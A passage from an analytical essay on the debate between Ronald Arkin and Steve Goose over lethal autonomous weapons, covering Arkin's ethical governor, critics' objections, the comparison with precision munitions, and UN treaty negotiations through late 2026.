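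Arkin replies that a robot on a narrow mission does not need a human's full moral faculties. He also notes that people can be wrong about what cannot be built, as they were about supersonic aircraft and submarines. But he accepts that identifying targets and recognizing the wounded are "profound technological challenges". AI has improved enough since 2016 that Sparrow's doubts about machines reasoning from context now seem weaker. It is harder to say whether a machine could reason from context reliably against an enemy trying to fool it, and the governor was never tested on this.

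Sparrow also objects that outperforming soldiers is the wrong standard, a problem that better engineering would not remove. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. The proper standard for deliberate or negligent killing may be perfection, and Arkin's lower standard makes sense only to people who judge a weapon by how many civilians die in total. Sparrow is right about crimes, but less so about honest mistakes. The law does not expect soldiers to avoid every mistake, and if a robot made fewer, that would be a serious reason to use it.

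### Who would own the weapons

In a letter about the exchange, Bjarte Østvold objected that Arkin assumes users will be benevolent and unable to corrupt the robots' moral performance. The governor's design supports this objection, because its two-key rule might stop an angry officer from deleting the protection for hospitals but would not stop a government that holds both keys. Arkin accepts that robots used without precautions could make violations worse, but he answers that existing law already holds scientists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers responsible. This would not deter a government that already ignores the law, though a ban might not deter it either.

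Second, Østvold argued that Arkin's reasons apply equally to automatic safeguards on weapons that people control. A governor could block a drone pilot's shot as well as a robot's. Arkin partly agrees, since his article welcomes software that would advise soldiers on ethics. He justifies going further by arguing that battle now moves too fast for people to make sound decisions. Sparrow adds that remotely controlled weapons depend on communications that an enemy can attack. These are good military reasons for autonomy, but they are humanitarian reasons only if weapons under human control, with the same safeguards, would kill more civilians than autonomous ones, which Arkin has not shown.

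Østvold also suggested that Arkin survey civilian victims of war crimes about whether they want such weapons. The idea is reasonable, but the answer would not settle much. Sparrow says of a similar argument that people who must choose between robots and badly trained soldiers are choosing under threat, and that their preference does not give anyone permission to attack them.

Vardi allows that Arkin may be right about what is technically possible, but expects protecting civilians to remain "a minor goal at best" for military designers. Arkin hopes to protect civilians without making missions less successful. Sometimes both are possible, as when a more accurate bomb hits the target and misses the house next door. But a governor also has to cancel attacks that would have succeeded, and armies have less reason to accept that. Arkin's best answer is the moratorium, because it would keep the weapons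 out of war until their humanitarian benefit had been shown. However, he wrote in 2013 that a ban seemed unenforceable and that even a moratorium was hard to imagine.

### The comparison with precision weapons

Arkin argues that Human Rights Watch already accepts his reasoning. He says the organization considers the use of precision-guided munitions in cities "a moral imperative", and that autonomous weapons could be mobile versions of these munitions. His 2015 article gives no source for the organization's view. His 2013 essay refers to a paper of 20 February 2003, which he says appeared in the *Lancet*. He appears to mean a Human Rights Watch briefing paper published on that date, *International Humanitarian Law Issues In A Potential War In Iraq*. Its summary discusses the legal duties of the warring parties and does not contain the phrase "moral imperative", which may therefore be Arkin's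 wording rather than a quotation.

Arkin's claim about the general attitude is better supported. In a report after the invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch said the greater use of precision-guided munitions in populated areas was one of the significant steps coalition forces took to protect civilians. In the same report, as reproduced in the ICRC's *Conduct of the air war*, it also found that American strikes on senior Iraqi leaders caused many of the air war's civilian casualties. Those strikes relied on intercepted satellite phone calls, and Docherty of Human Rights Watch told RFE/RL that the United States had used "a precise munition but with imprecise intelligence".

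Her remark reflects the main weakness of the comparison, which is that a guided bomb accurately hits a target someone else has chosen, while an autonomous weapon would also choose the target. In Iraq, the choice of targets was what went wrong. Arkin is aware of the difference, and in 2020 he described his goal as a new generation of munitions guided to avoid civilians as well as to find targets. But the good record of guided bombs does not show that anyone can build such munitions.

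### Doubting the goal and doubting AI

Arkin challenges his fellow researchers. If they collectively declared that machines could never follow the law of war better than people, even on narrow missions where people are often at their worst, he would take that as a claim that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable.

The challenge has some logic. If AI can eventually match every human ability, it can match a soldier's ability to tell a fighter from a civilian. Anyone who expects human-level AI should therefore hesitate to call Arkin's goal impossible, and that conclusion is harder to avoid now than it was in 2015. But many critics say only that the goal is far off or that nobody has shown it to be feasible, and neither claim implies that AI is impossible. The challenge is also hard to reconcile with bounded morality. Arkin argues that narrow missions do not require anything like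 general intelligence, so a robot could fail at them without proving much about AI as a whole. The challenge also does not affect people who think a machine should not make the decision however well it performs.

It also makes Arkin's offer to accept a ban weaker than it seems. He sets no deadline and no test that the research could fail, and in 2020 he still wrote that the answer would have to wait until further research was complete. If only a general admission that AI has failed would persuade him that the goal is out of reach, he will probably never have to support a ban.

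## Where the two part, and the record since 2015

In 2015, neither Goose nor Arkin wanted armies to field autonomous weapons any time soon, and both wanted people to keep control over the use of force. But Goose wanted a permanent halt, while Arkin would lift the halt once robots could protect civilians better than soldiers do.

### Whether good performance could lift the halt

Suppose an army ran a fair trial in which a robot made fewer fatal mistakes than well-trained soldiers on the same mission. Arkin would then allow a "careful, graded introduction" of the weapon. Goose would still refuse, because a dictator could use a reliable weapon too, and because he thinks machines should not make life-and-death decisions at all. Trial results could therefore settle the question only for people who judge a weapon mainly by how many civilians it kills. They could not answer the argument that letting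 machines make those decisions violates human dignity. Testing Goose's fear that the weapons would spread would require different evidence, such as whether armies that buy them for narrow purposes use them only for those purposes and keep them out of other hands.

In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, Arkin supports a moratorium on "development and deployment" until robots can outperform soldiers, but he also calls for a "robust research agenda" to get them there. It is hard to see how robots could reach that standard if development stops until they do. He probably means that laboratory work would continue, and that development begins when an army orders a weapon for service. The ethical governor, which his team tested only in simulation, would then count as research.

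But a simulation with made-up blast radii cannot show that a robot spares civilians. That would take trials with real sensors and weapons, against people trying to fool the machine, and an army that had run such trials would already have done most of the development. Arkin warns his colleagues that if their research has any value, "someone somewhere someday will put it to work in a military system". He means that refusing military money does not free them of responsibility. The warning also suggests that a halt would be hard to maintain while the research went on.

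Goose's treaty would be stricter, but perhaps less so than it looks. It would outlaw research explicitly intended for autonomous weapons, which would have covered Arkin's governor as he described it. The same software would be legal on a remotely piloted drone, so Arkin could have continued much of his work on weapons that people control. But he could not have tested a complete autonomous weapon, and without such tests nobody could find out whether he was right.

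Four years later, Arkin reached a compromise with some supporters of a ban. He wrote *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019) with a group that included Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, who had announced the 2015 open letter. The group began by acknowledging both that autonomous weapons present "a host of legal, ethical, moral, and strategic challenges" and that AI could improve compliance with the law of war and reduce harm to noncombatants. They recommended a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, along with research on reducing civilian harm.

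This is closer to Arkin's position than to Goose's, since the halt would expire and research would continue. It is also narrower than the moratorium Arkin wanted in 2015, because it would leave out weapons that target vehicles or ships. But a time limit leaves open what result would justify lifting the halt. For a trial to settle that, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on the mission, the acceptable error rate and who would judge the outcome.

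### Whether the weapons spare civilians

Much of the news about AI in war does not test Arkin's claim, which concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Most military drones still need a person to control them, so a count of civilians killed by drones would mostly measure how human pilots behave. The automated tools that Human Rights Watch has documented in Israel's military do not test the claim either. When software recommends a target and an officer approves it, a bad outcome may come from poor data, a hurried officer or a commander who accepts high civilian losses.

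Weapons that choose their own targets have moved from forecast to limited use. Bergstrom (2019) wrote in *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* that no military had deployed them. By 2022, more than a dozen nations were working on highly capable versions, and some forces were already using such weapons in conflicts, according to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology. In November 2026, activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* said that armies had used drones that strike on their own in select cases, but not widely.

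Transformer's opinion article *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* suggests much heavier use, with autonomous weapons causing daily battlefield casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The difference may come down to definitions. If a pilot picks out a truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred meters, some people would call that drone autonomous, although a person selected the target. The casualties could also be mostly soldiers, in which case they would be little evidence about harm to civilians.

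Some civilians appear to have died. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, an article in the newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, refers to reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story that The News International published, describes growing alarm about the weapons' use in Sudan and the Middle East as well. Such deaths are evidence that the weapons are not safe for civilians today, but Arkin never said they were. He said that robots might eventually do better than soldiers, and a death count without a comparison cannot show whether soldiers would have killed more.

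A proper comparison would take one type of mission and measure how many civilians die for each military target destroyed by autonomous weapons, by piloted weapons with the same safeguards, and by well-trained troops. Researchers would need records to know whether a person or a machine chose each target, and armies have little reason to release them.

One reply to Arkin, *A Few Thoughts on “Killer Robots”*, accepts that it is reasonable to learn what a ban would give up before imposing one. But it objects that Arkin considers only cases in which robots and soldiers do comparable work. Armies often choose autonomy for tasks that were impossible before, or for urgent jobs where a remote link is too slow or too weak.

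The objection is a good one because autonomy can increase total civilian deaths even if it makes each strike safer. Suppose piloted drones kill 8 civilians for every 100 targets they hit, and autonomous drones kill 5. If jamming had limited an army to 100 successful strikes and autonomy lets it carry out 400, civilian deaths rise from 8 to 20. The extra strikes might save lives by shortening the war, but Arkin's comparison with soldiers would not measure either effect.

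The war in Ukraine falls within one of the limits Arkin set on autonomous weapons, since it is a high-intensity war between states. If the weapons turn out to have a bad record there, he could answer that nobody built them for narrow missions with an ethical governor on board. That would be a fair defense of his claim about what is technically possible, but a weaker defense of his policy, because Vardi and Østvold doubted in 2015 that armies would build the weapons the way he proposed.

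Researchers could check that doubt without casualty figures by looking at whether defense ministries require manufacturers to supply software that can cancel an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If armies field these weapons for years without that requirement, Arkin could be right about the technology and still wrong to expect fewer civilian deaths.

### Whether states will accept a legal line

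Goose wrote in 2015 that a preemptive ban was "achievable" and "the only possible approach" that would deal with the dangers. He had some grounds for optimism, since no state said it was pursuing the weapons and most states at the talks wanted to discuss meaningful human control. At the next meeting, in April 2016, 94 states agreed by consensus to recommend a formal group of experts, as Wallach described in Communications of the ACM.

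Support for a complete ban grew but stayed a minority position. Five states had called for one in 2014. By July 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 26, along with more than 100 that wanted some kind of legally binding instrument. Many governments evidently wanted new law but not the complete ban Goose advocated.

Goose's side then changed its proposal. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) told the states meeting in Geneva that, for the campaign, requiring meaningful human control and prohibiting autonomous weapons were "two sides of the same coin". Four years later, Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended the kind of treaty it still proposes, which would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack such control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

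The willingness to regulate some of the weapons was new. In 2018 any weapon that selected its own targets counted as outside human control by definition, but by 2022 some such weapons could be acceptable if armies restricted them properly. The wider campaign now also asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) described the campaign as a coalition of more than 270 groups in 70 countries.

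In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric called for something similar, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). They want a binding treaty that would prohibit both autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people.

By giving up the blanket ban, Goose's side moved partly toward Arkin, who had asked states to regulate the weapons' use "instead of prohibiting them entirely". The proposed treaty would still ban the robots he suggested for missions such as countering snipers, because they would normally target people. Machines that hunt submarines or shoot down missiles could remain legal.

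Goose's old worry about limits also applies to the new line, because an army whose drones can recognize tanks may need little more than new software to make them recognize people.

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to ask the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

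The margin overstates the agreement, because "an instrument" need not be legally binding. Løvold said 130 countries support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts those backing binding rules halfway through the CCW's November conference. The smaller number matters more for the talks, although the CCW's membership of only 128 countries may partly explain the gap.

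The public seems to favor a treaty too. Løvold cites an October 2026 survey in which 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. The British figure is far above the 56 percent who opposed autonomous weapons in the 2015 survey, but the questions differ, since a person can want a treaty to control these weapons without wanting to ban them all. The newer survey also came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue.

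The CCW needs consensus to adopt decisions, while the General Assembly can adopt them by a two-thirds majority, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out. The drawback of the consensus rule was clear in September 2026, when the expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument after American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch thought the text did not reflect all the progress made, but its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

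States then considered two timetables for the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross again urged states to act (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

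The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. States kept Schialer's date, agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. According to The News International, about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

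The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country that favors new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's view seems about right. The opponents of binding rules kept their veto and avoided any commitment to a treaty, but did not get the open-ended discussions they wanted.

Goose's forecast has held up poorly so far. Eleven years after his article there is no treaty, and since armies have already used some of these weapons, a ban could no longer be wholly preemptive. His organization no longer treats a complete ban as the only workable approach. The United States and Israel, the two holdouts he named in 2015, now oppose binding rules, and Russia has joined them. He was more accurate about armies, which he described as marching toward greater autonomy with "no stop signs in their path".

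Supporters of a treaty could stop waiting for consensus. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Goose has experience with this approach, which campaigners used to obtain the landmine and cluster munition treaties. But the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, and the treaty would then depend on stigma to restrain the armies most able to build the weapons.

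An agreed text in 2028 would show only that states can put limits in writing. It would be stronger evidence if a major military power gave up an autonomous weapon it had found useful in war. The Pentagon's 1995 decision on blinding lasers was easier because it had no military need for them.
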